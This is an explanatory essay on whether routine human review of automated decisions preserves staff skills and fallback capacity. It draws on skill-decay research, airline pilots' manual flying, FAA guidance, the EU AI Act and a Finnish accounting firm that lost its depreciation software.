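# Routine human review as a way to keep skills and fallback capacity alive

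## The argument for review as practice

Many organisations that automate a decision still require review, meaning that someone must check or approve the automated output before it takes effect. For example, a public office might use software to propose a decision on each disability benefit claim, which a caseworker then reads and approves. On most claims, the software is right more often than the caseworker would be alone. If the supplier takes the software offline for three weeks, claims keep arriving and the caseworkers have to decide them from the file.

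The usual defence of required review is that reviewers catch the software's mistakes. This defence gets weaker as the software gets better, since a reviewer who is less accurate than the system will overturn good decisions along with bad ones. A second defence would stand even if the caseworkers never caught an error. On this view, reviewing keeps them in practice, and so preserves the office's fallback capacity, meaning its ability to carry on at a stated quality and volume without its usual automation. That argument needs four premises:

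1. People will sometimes have to take over.
2. Their skill fades without practice.
3. Reviewing automated outputs is practice of the right kind.
4. Nothing cheaper keeps the skill as well.

The evidence from pilots, accountants, software developers, endoscopists, radiologists, reactor operators and organisations that lost their computer systems tests premises 3 and 4 more than the others. A caseworker can approve proposals all day without forming any judgment of the claims, a habit known as rubber-stamping. An office that wants to keep its staff in practice could instead buy them simulator time or have them decide a fixed share of real claims with the software off.

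### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry long predates current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators still have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

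Lost practice does harm when an operator has to take over from automation. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced operator. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve more easily what they use often, and because they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing whether the action worked. Yet takeover usually happens when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the monitors of her time, who had once run plants by hand, were relying on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. This second problem, now called never-skilling, occurs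 when people fail to acquire a skill because automation did the work from which they would have learned it.

All this supports the premise that skill fades, but not the idea that reviewing keeps it alive. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also raised a problem that applies directly to the benefits office. If the computer has the job because human judgment was not good enough, the person checking it has no sound basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept.

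Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, where that was impossible, practise on a simulator. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require training on an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Aviation has used both manual practice and simulators, and the US regulator has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand in ordinary operations. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual control, may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little experience from the work itself.

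She also argued that people do not always need to take over. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, the process should stop itself. If a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, only an automatic response is fast enough. A practised human is needed for work that cannot simply stop and that fails slowly enough for someone to think. Benefit claims fit that description well, but the argument for review as practice does not apply to the plenty of automated work that does not fit it.

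### How fast unused skills fade

Many experiments have measured how much skill people lose without practice, and how quickly. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled experiments in which people learned a task, took a test, and took it again after a period without practice. They expressed the change as an effect size, d, which is the later average score minus the earlier one, divided by the standard deviation. After removing outliers, they had 178 data points covering 8,719 people, with an average loss of 0.95 standard deviations.

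Loss generally grew with the length of the gap, but unevenly. Within a day of training, people had lost nothing. After one to seven days the loss was 1.01 standard deviations, but studies with gaps of one to three months averaged only 0.65, presumably because they used different tasks. Beyond a year the loss was about 1.3, based on three data points (the abstract gives 1.4). If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.3 puts the average person below roughly nine in ten of the scores people reached straight after training. The paper's discussion section wrongly describes this as performance at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, confusing a percentile with a percentage of the earlier score.

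The kind of task made a clearer difference:

| Kind of task or measure | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 0.75 |
| Cognitive tasks | 1.15 |
| Performance measured by speed | 0.32 |
| Performance measured by accuracy | 1.00 |

Deciding a benefit claim is cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so in both comparisons it belongs to the category that decayed more. These figures call for caution because Arthur and colleagues pooled all gap lengths and the categories overlap unevenly. The uneven overlap probably explains the odd result that fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, held up better than continuous tasks, such as tracking. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, reports the reverse for fixed sequences but also links heavier cognitive demands to more decay.

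The bigger weakness is the data, about 88 percent of which came from laboratories. Tatel (2023) pointed out in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that 51 percent of the data points involved a gap of a week or less and only 2 percent a gap of more than a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) drew on far more evidence, 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, and treated time as a continuous variable. It found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, or about one standard deviation a year. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after roughly 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. These numbers cover only skills with a motor component, so they apply better to a pilot's manual flying than to a caseworker's judgment.

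This research measures what happens when people stop doing a task altogether. It does not show whether reviewing work maintains skill, which is the most important question for required review. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which participants rehearsed the task in their heads, because they counted that as practice. A caseworker who reads forty proposals a day has not stopped altogether, and may be getting full practice, some, or hardly any. Performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when people were later tested under the conditions in which they had learned, and by 2.07 when the conditions differed. The second figure is based on only four data points, and the comparison concerns testing, not practice. Still, it is some reason to be careful about assuming that skill built up by approving finished proposals will carry over to starting from a blank file.

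### Why an organisation would let the skill go

If fallback skill is valuable, a well-run office might be expected to preserve it without any rule. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a reason to doubt this. In their model an organisation uses both an automated checker and human experts to find errors, and it pays to keep the experts in practice. Write m for the probability of missing an error while the checker works, K for the level of human skill and G for the precision of the checker. The result turns on one condition:

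∂²m / ∂K ∂G > 0

In words, the more precise the checker is, the fewer additional errors an extra unit of human skill removes. The last hour of practice then no longer pays for itself, and the organisation cuts it. (The condition holds throughout their model when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 percent; under stricter limits skill and checker can reinforce each other over part of the range.)

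In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the least informative checker catches 86.8 percent of errors as long as nothing breaks down, and one with the best checker catches 99.3 percent. But the organisation with the best checker keeps up no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for staff who had the least informative checker. Rebuilding starts at once and narrows the gap to 6 points within ten periods. Gan and Gan chose the parameters behind these percentages, so they are not a forecast for a real office, but the mechanism carries over. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because doing so is cheaper on average.

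This is a decent argument for having some rule, but a weaker one for a rule about approvals. Gan and Gan want organisations to show that staff can detect a specified error without the checker, and they warn that counting course hours or demanding human clicks does not show this. They also allow that simulation or designed exercises may replace routine work, citing medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific skills. They would have each organisation find out, task by task, whether exercises also reproduce the range of cases that people meet in ordinary work.

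### Three problems that look alike

A caseworker may do badly after the software goes down because she has lost a skill she once had. The remedy for this loss, called deskilling, is practice.

She may also be as skilled as ever but not know which claims are half finished, what the office told a claimant last week, or why the software put one file on hold. Bainbridge treated this kind of knowledge separately from skill. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone monitoring an automated plant who must suddenly take over has no time to do this. This knowledge comes from involvement in the current work or from a good handover, not from years of practice.

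Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss what the aid fails to flag. It affects people whose skill and knowledge of the situation are intact, including experts. Gan and Gan cite a review in which neither training nor instructions had prevented it. The bias causes errors while the software is running, because there must be an aid to defer to. A caseworker who defers too readily to the system might still decide claims well when it is off.

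The three often occur together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe all of them in people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps without direct human involvement. They also describe approval fatigue, in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop looking closely at the requests. But evidence for one of these problems is poor evidence for another. A study in which reviewers accept bad advice does not show that they have lost the ability to do the work alone. After AI arrived in their clinics, endoscopists' detection fell when they worked without it, which is evidence about skill, or perhaps effort, much more than about automation bias.

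### Four occasions for takeover

What staff need also depends on how the automation fails. In an announced outage, everyone knows the system is down and staff must take over its work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of oversight handover and distinguish it from error detection, in which a person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. Handover requires unaided skill, enough staff, and files they can still open. An office that has halved its staff since buying the software will fall behind in an outage however skilled the remaining caseworkers are.

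In a silent failure, the software keeps producing proposals but they are wrong, perhaps because claims have changed since its developers built it. Bainbridge described automatic controllers that compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. Someone has to notice the failure before anyone can take over, and automation bias makes reviewers less likely to notice. Required review is defended both as a way to catch errors and as a way to keep skills in practice, and a reviewer who still forms her own judgment does both.

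Sometimes the system works normally but a case falls outside its range, such as a claim under a law passed last month. These cases are few but hard, and staff meet them without the easier ones that used to prepare them. Bainbridge made the general point that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult.

Withdrawal is the longest-lasting of the four. A supplier discontinues the product or a regulator orders the office to stop using it, and there may be no date for its return. With months of notice, an office could retrain its people instead of keeping them in practice all along. Without notice, it has to rely on the skill it already has until new training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate that if skill shrinks by 10 percent each period and training takes four periods to take effect, an office that needs a skill level of 1 throughout must start with 1.372,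 because skill shrinks three times before the training takes effect.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight of AI, but it barely addresses maintaining people's skills. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Article 14 contains no general duty to approve each output. The closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified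 it, with an exception for some police, migration, border and asylum uses.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support, though they may decide how to organise their own resources to do this. They must also suspend a system without undue delay if they have reason to think its use presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. A suspension can force people to take over the system's work suddenly, but neither article requires that anyone be able to carry on that work.

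Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify that they could do the work when the AI is unavailable. The standard is vague even for ordinary operation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is truly effective as a continuing challenge. An office could comply with the wording of both articles even if its well-trained caseworkers had not decided a claim without AI help in five years.

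There is some time to settle this. According to the annotated copy of *Article 26* on the AI Act Documents site, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

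## Airline pilots and manual flying

Airline pilots spend most of their working hours monitoring automated systems that handle the flying they were trained to do. Two qualified pilots sit at the controls, and either may have to take over within seconds. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged airlines to let pilots turn off the automation on ordinary flights to maintain their manual flying skills. Researchers have also tested working pilots in simulators without automation to see which skills they had kept.

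### What the automation leaves to the pilot

The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle sets engine power to hold the speed. The flight director calculates the control inputs the aircraft needs and displays them as cues that a pilot flying by hand can follow. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from point to point. When pilots fly from the basic instruments alone, without the flight director's cues, they call it flying on raw data.

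The FAA has estimated that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas, cites flight data showing that pilots at three large airlines flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight. Most of that time presumably came just after takeoff and just before landing.

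Some manual flying is compulsory, because pilots may not engage the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff unless the FAA has approved a lower height. But opportunities for voluntary practice have been shrinking. By early 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 arrival, departure and approach procedures that rely on automated navigation. Pilots also have to use the autopilot at high altitude, where aircraft now pass with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

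### Recent practice counts for more than long experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. All had just completed their annual licence check, and none had failed it. Each pilot flew a full-motion simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They flew an instrument approach in a crosswind, then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway. An examiner judged that 78 percent met the standard the airline wanted and 22 percent were tolerable but weak. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and nearly always agreed.

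Total flying hours had no statistically significant correlation with any measure of performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily on the approach (r = −0.436, after controlling for total hours). The number of these recent manual approaches ranged from none to ten and averaged three. About 19 percent (r²) of the variation in airspeed control that remained after controlling for total hours was associated with recent practice. Ebbatson singles out airspeed because poor speed control has contributed to many accidents involving weak manual flying.

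Ebbatson had more than 70 measures of performance to compare with recent practice, so three or four should have reached significance by chance. Twelve did, all in the same direction, which is reassuring. A more serious problem is that pilots largely choose when to disconnect the autopilot. Those who fly well may do it more often, so skill could be causing the practice.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had a design less open to that objection. An airline's scheduling department randomly selected 126 of its pilots, and how often they landed depended mainly on whether they flew short or long routes. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the details of the four groups:

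| Group | Average total flight hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (Airbus A320) | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains (Airbus A320) | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers (Airbus A340) | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains (Airbus A340) | 14,969 | 3.5 |

In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind with a cloud base of 270 feet. The short-haul pilots stayed closer to the ideal path than the long-haul pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice was a significantly better predictor of performance than time since flight school, total hours or hours on the aircraft type. RASG-PA quotes their remark that long-haul first officers generally had more difficulty than short-haul ones, who had about half as many hours.

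The later analysis of the same flights gives some idea of what the practice preserved. On the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct descent, 78 percent of short-haul pilots mainly kept correcting their deviations, against 57 percent of long-haul pilots. The others more often tolerated a steady error. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because the two groups flew different aircraft, although Airbus designed them to handle alike. Landing also gives pilots practice in more than moving the controls, including planning a descent, managing speed and talking to air traffic control. The study therefore supports frequent landings more directly than switching off the autopilot.

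Pilots' reports of how much they practise may be a poor guide to their skill. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes a study in which 30 pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data. About three-quarters said they practised such skills often, yet their average grades fell well below the FAA's standard. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, the averages ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns (the circuits aircraft fly while waiting), on a five-point scale where the standard was 4.

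### The thinking fades more than the handling

Ebbatson and Haslbeck mainly studied how precisely pilots control an aircraft. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) separated that control from the thinking that manual flight requires, and found the thinking weaker. Their 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and had an average of 17,844 flight hours. In a simulator, they flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. They flew these by hand, both with the flight director on and on raw data, and the researchers used a fully automated arrival for comparison. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or off the scale of the course indicator.

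The pilots' handling remained mostly sound. On the arrival and the approach, the level of automation made no statistically significant difference, though with 16 pilots only a large difference would have been detectable. The pilots had more trouble controlling speed on the missed approach, the busiest phase. Most had little recent practice flying on raw data, and only two reported flying at least sometimes with all the automation off.

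The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so that the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this in training and none still practised it. Operating the equipment was easy enough, and 15 of them tuned the beacon and 15 found their way to it. The serious errors came when the pilot had to keep track of the flight and work out what should happen next:

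- Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend.
- Four did not set the final approach course.
- Seven misplaced the point at which they had to break off the approach.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off.

Only one pilot made none of these errors.

In the last test, the researchers introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the automatic warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. Twelve of the 16 followed the bad altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning shook the control column. Half the group had at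 most two such warnings before solving the problem, and the rest had 4 to 13.

Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the faults than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover a few familiar failures and not carry over to others. An exercise that people expect may test their memory of it more than the skill it is meant to measure, a problem that also arises in training reactor operators.

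Older research found a similar pattern. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, people learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. Arthur and colleagues likewise found larger losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bicycle, which people rarely lose once they have learned them well.

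Handling still needs some practice. The differences Ebbatson and Haslbeck found were smaller than Casner's thresholds for an error, so the three studies are compatible. A pilot out of practice flies less precisely but usually still safely. Casner and colleagues call this rustiness. They had no earlier scores for their pilots, so they could not measure how much anyone had lost. Their comparison between handling and thinking was also not quite fair, because 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, whereas none practised navigating by beacon. Some of the gap may come from that difference in practice rather than from the nature of the skills.

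### What manual skill can explain in an accident

People who argue for manual flying often cite two accidents. The first was the crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never regained control. All 228 people on board died. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

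Poor handling partly explains the accident. The pilot's control inputs were wrong, and the crew had not trained in manual handling at high altitude. But the BEA also found that the crew failed to recognise the stall, and a pilot who does not know that the wing has stalled has no reason to begin a recovery, however well he can perform one. Casner's false-airspeed test resembles this accident, though it took place at low altitude and most of the pilots lowered the nose when the warning came. It suggests that experienced pilots can struggle with contradictory readings even when their basic handling is sound.

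Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew did not properly understand the aircraft's automation, let the speed decay because they monitored it badly, and did not break off the landing properly. A pilot used to flying visual approaches by hand would probably have managed the descent better. But two of the three failures were in understanding and watching the automation, which pilots do not directly practise when they fly with all of it switched off.

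RASG-PA cites the same crash as evidence of what happens when pilots lack manual practice. It then concedes that one extreme event in a vast worldwide operation may not indicate a statistical relationship, and turns to Haslbeck and Hoermann's simulator study for better evidence. RASG-PA is right to give the study more weight, because a crash investigation can show that a crew flew badly, but measuring how much practice would have helped requires a comparison with similar crews who had practised more.

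The FAA now draws a similar distinction in *Flightpath Management* (2022), its main guidance on the subject, which defines manual flying as a combination of physical, cognitive and communication skills. The agency also notes that accident and incident reports show a pattern of pilots making manual-flying errors in abnormal situations because of weaknesses in their thinking.

### From a safety alert to an advisory circular

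The FAA's policy began with Safety Alert for Operators 13002, issued in January 2013, which encouraged airlines to promote manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Later that year a working group of regulators, airlines and researchers reported weaknesses in pilots' manual skills. In August 2016 the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), which advises the FAA on pilot training, proposed fuller guidance in its *Recommendation 16-9*. The committee wanted pilots to practise manual flying beyond the first and last thousand feet of a flight, where they already fly by hand.

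Most of that proposal went into alert 17007, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), and then into Advisory Circular 120-123 of November 2022, the guidance mentioned above. FAA still listed the circular as active in January 2026. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically, for "the entire departure and arrival phases and potentially the entire flight." It also recommends that they allow and encourage different combinations of automation, with these as examples:

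| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | On | Steers by following cues |
| On | Off | Off | Steers by following cues and sets the power |
| Off | Off | Off | Steers on raw data and sets the power |
| On | On | Off | Sets the power while the autopilot steers |
| Off | Off | On | Steers on raw data |

The 2017 alert listed the last combination only for training, while the circular includes it for passenger flights too. Practising combinations makes sense because automation often fails only partly. A pilot who can fly with everything on or everything off may still be unsure who or what is controlling the speed when one system drops out. Casner and colleagues found that pilots missed more speed and altitude assignments when they steered by hand and left the autothrottle on, possibly because they misunderstood how it worked without the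 autopilot.

The FAA states in the circular that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law". Airlines may meet the related training requirements in other ways, but the requirements themselves are binding. A rule that the FAA issued in November 2013 has required airlines since 2019 to train pilots in manoeuvres such as manual departures and arrivals, flight without reliable airspeed readings, and recovery from stalls. US pilots therefore have to practise manual flying in training, but the FAA only encourages airlines to let them do it with passengers on board.

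A separate binding rule, section 121.439 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an airline use a pilot only if that person has made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This is a recency rule, meaning that a person may do a job only after practising it within a stated recent period. It is easy to check but requires little practice. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90. They flew for a European airline, but their rate was more than twice the American minimum, and they still flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues. The rule also doesn't require practice in the navigation and fault-finding that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble.

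The FAA has avoided the obvious next step of requiring a certain number of manual flying hours. Its 2017 alert and 2022 circular both advise airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. ACT ARC said in 2016 that it knew of no evidence for any specific target and that the subject should be reopened if some appeared. The available studies show that pilots with more recent practice do better, but not how much practice is enough or at what point more stops helping.

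### No count of how often pilots fly by hand

In January 2016, three years after the FAA's first alert encouraging manual flying, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA also had not found out whether its alert had led to more manual flying. The auditors had visited nine randomly selected airlines and the FAA offices that oversaw them. Two of the nine airlines actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, according to PBS's *Report: Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*.

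The auditors found that the FAA also had trouble assessing monitoring, the part of a pilot's job most like reviewing someone else's work. Only 5 of the 19 initial simulator training plans they examined specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for call-outs, in which pilots state aloud what they have done or noticed. A call-out shows that a pilot spoke at the right moment but not that the pilot was monitoring well, just as a caseworker's approval does not show that she reviewed the case. The audit mentions better tests, such as whether a pilot notices a change in the autopilot's settings.

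Airlines can use flight data to count manual flying, as the three airlines in RASG-PA's advisory did. But the same data can discourage pilots from flying by hand. Airlines analyse it to find departures from the expected speed or path, and a pilot flying by hand will usually produce more of these than the autopilot would. Pilots who fear being punished for them have a good reason to leave the autopilot on, so RASG-PA asks airlines to dispel that fear and to accept more variation from pilots who are practising.

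Airline policies can also limit manual flying. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, surveyed 5,650 pilots about manual flying. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 62 percent of respondents said their airline did not allow and support it without limitations, although 70 percent said their airline did so within specific limits. Of the respondents there, 28 percent said their recent manual flying on ordinary flights consisted only of takeoff and landing, which is close to the minimum the work requires.

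### Practising with passengers on board

The main objection to this policy is that passengers bear some of the risk when pilots practice. RASG-PA begins its own case for manual flying by noting that new cockpit technology has come with lower fatal accident rates. Flying by hand also takes attention that the crew could otherwise give to traffic, weather and the radio.

Ebbatson's thesis opens with an accident involving an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands airport. The crew chose to fly the approach by hand because the weather was fairly good. They kept the flight director on but forgot to select its approach mode, so it gave them no cue to descend. When they noticed that they were too high, they switched it off and continued on raw instrument data. The deviation was minor and they had room to correct it, but the pilot could not stabilise the approach and let the speed fall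 too far. The aircraft landed heavily and its tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. British investigators named the pilot's inadequate manual skill as a significant contributing factor.

The accident shows why airlines need pilots who can fly by hand, but also that a pilot who has lost the skill is dangerous when he practises with passengers aboard. Hand flying on ordinary flights suits competent pilots who want to maintain their skills. Pilots who have fallen below that level need to practise in a simulator first, and the FAA's circular asks airlines to plan how pilots regain proficiency after an absence.

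The guidance deals with the risk mainly by limiting when pilots practise. The captain decides each time based on the weather, terrain, time of day, fatigue, crew experience, traffic, condition of the aircraft and difficulty of the procedure. Airlines should identify the conditions and airspace that require the autopilot. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as banning all manual flying at night or requiring it in all clear daytime weather. ACT ARC wanted each airline to do a formal risk assessment before writing its policy, and RASG-PA recommends that, before practising, crews agree when they will switch the automation off and back on.

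These limits are sensible, but they move the practice towards easy flights. Flying by hand in calm, quiet conditions is imperfect preparation for an automation failure in bad weather. The FAA addresses this by combining ordinary flights with simulator sessions, where pilots can meet dangerous conditions safely. It asks airlines to include unexpected scenarios, because pilots know many standard exercises so well that the results may not reflect their underlying skill.

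Pilots with long careers on the same large aircraft may also lack practice. Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest, and those resting during the departure or arrival get no practice from it. The circular recommends that airlines give these pilots regular time at the controls. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest a more radical change, such as having long-haul pilots also fly short routes. They would get more landings without switching off any automation, so passengers would bear no extra risk from manual flying, but the airline would have to keep them qualified and rostered on more than one kind of operation.

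Some evidence also suggests that lost handling skill comes back quickly. According to a 2011 master's thesis by Puentes, quoted by RASG-PA, flying skill returned to as much as 75 percent of proficiency within five minutes of practice after a break. That would not help a crew whose autopilot disconnects without notice, since the first five minutes may decide the outcome. It may matter more to an office, where a three-week outage leaves time to relearn, although Puentes studied flying and not how people judge claims.

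### Watching the autopilot as a form of required review

Manual flying is a poor precedent for required review because the pilot does the task instead of checking the automation's work. The equivalent in the benefits office would be requiring caseworkers to decide a set share of claims with the software off. The FAA recommends that pilots fly manually, but it does not recommend a set amount, because evidence is lacking.

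Standard airline procedure includes something close to required review, since pilots must oversee what the automation does. When the flight management computer calculates where the descent should begin, they are supposed to check it with a rough calculation. When it turns onto a new course, they should check the chart to confirm that the course is right. Pilots still showed the weaknesses that Ebbatson, Haslbeck and Casner measured. The European regulator noted in a 2013 bulletin, cited by ACT ARC, that continuous use of automated systems does not help pilots maintain their manual skills.

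Following the flight director by hand falls between checking and doing, because the pilot moves the controls but the computer has already calculated where the aircraft should go. Casner and colleagues judged that this "probably falls short" of keeping pilots' instrument-scanning skills sharp. An office might get a similar result if caseworkers had to type out each decision themselves with the software's proposal beside the form. They would do more than click to approve, but they would not have to weigh the evidence.

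Reviewing might still preserve some of the thinking if people actually do it. Casner and colleagues looked for this effect by asking the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7 percent when they steered with the flight director's cues, and 6.9 percent when they flew on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, or about 30 percent of the variation) and had more stall warnings during the false-airspeed test (r = 0.76). The researchers interpreted this to mean that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing keep their cognitive skills, while those who let it run lose them.

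That would support required review, since attentive reviewers would get real practice. But the correlations come from 16 people tested on a single day, and other explanations are possible. A tired pilot's mind would have wandered more that day, and the pilot would also have flown worse, without having lost any skill over the years. Some people may simply be less attentive in every kind of flying. To find out whether active monitoring preserves skill, researchers would have to assign some pilots to monitor actively for months, leave others to their usual habits, and then test both groups without the automation. Casner and colleagues called for this kind of research but doubted that people could be made to monitor better, because it is hard to stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

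Caseworkers have some advantages over pilots. A claim doesn't change while the caseworker reads it, so she has time to form her own view before looking at the proposed decision, and a colleague can correct a practice decision before it takes effect. But deciding claims is less like steering than like the navigation and fault-finding in Casner's study, where most pilots made mistakes despite long experience and daily supervision of the automation.

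## Accountants whose software was taken away

Deciding benefit claims has more in common with accounting than with flying. Accountants apply detailed rules to one file after another, the rules change often, and there is usually time to check a result before sending it out. Accountants at one Finnish firm had to resume work by hand that software had done for years, and found that they could not do it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account.

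The researchers call the firm AccComp and use invented names for its staff. It had nearly 1,000 employees and did accounting for other companies, including energy companies with complicated assets.

### What the software did

A fixed asset is something a company uses for years, such as a building or a machine. Accountants spread its cost over those years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation a company records in its own accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax, and accountants have to track the difference. Suppose a company writes off €20,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts this year but deducts only €15,000 for tax. It can deduct the remaining €5,000 only in a later year. When a company has many assets and several years of such differences, an error is hard to trace. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly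 by doing it.

AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought specialised software. After that, they entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, allocated the differences between them, and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and the vendor updated it when the law changed. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) notes that the software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

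The accountants still entered the data, sent off the reports and dealt with the tax office. They were legally responsible for their clients' records and were supposed to check the reports, but over time they began submitting them unchecked. When the tax office had a question, an accountant called Mary copied the software's suggested answer into her reply.

### The errors that followed

In 2015, AccComp's management decided to bring all its accounting into one system. The new system had no functions specifically for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage depreciation in Excel. Before the change, they had asked for certain features to be carried over, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old software did. One accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that allocated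 the depreciation differences.

Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. According to the 2018 paper, nobody had allocated the differences for two years. Amy, an accountant, said the team had not really known that the old software had done this or that it needed doing. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old software's vendor, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures from then on.

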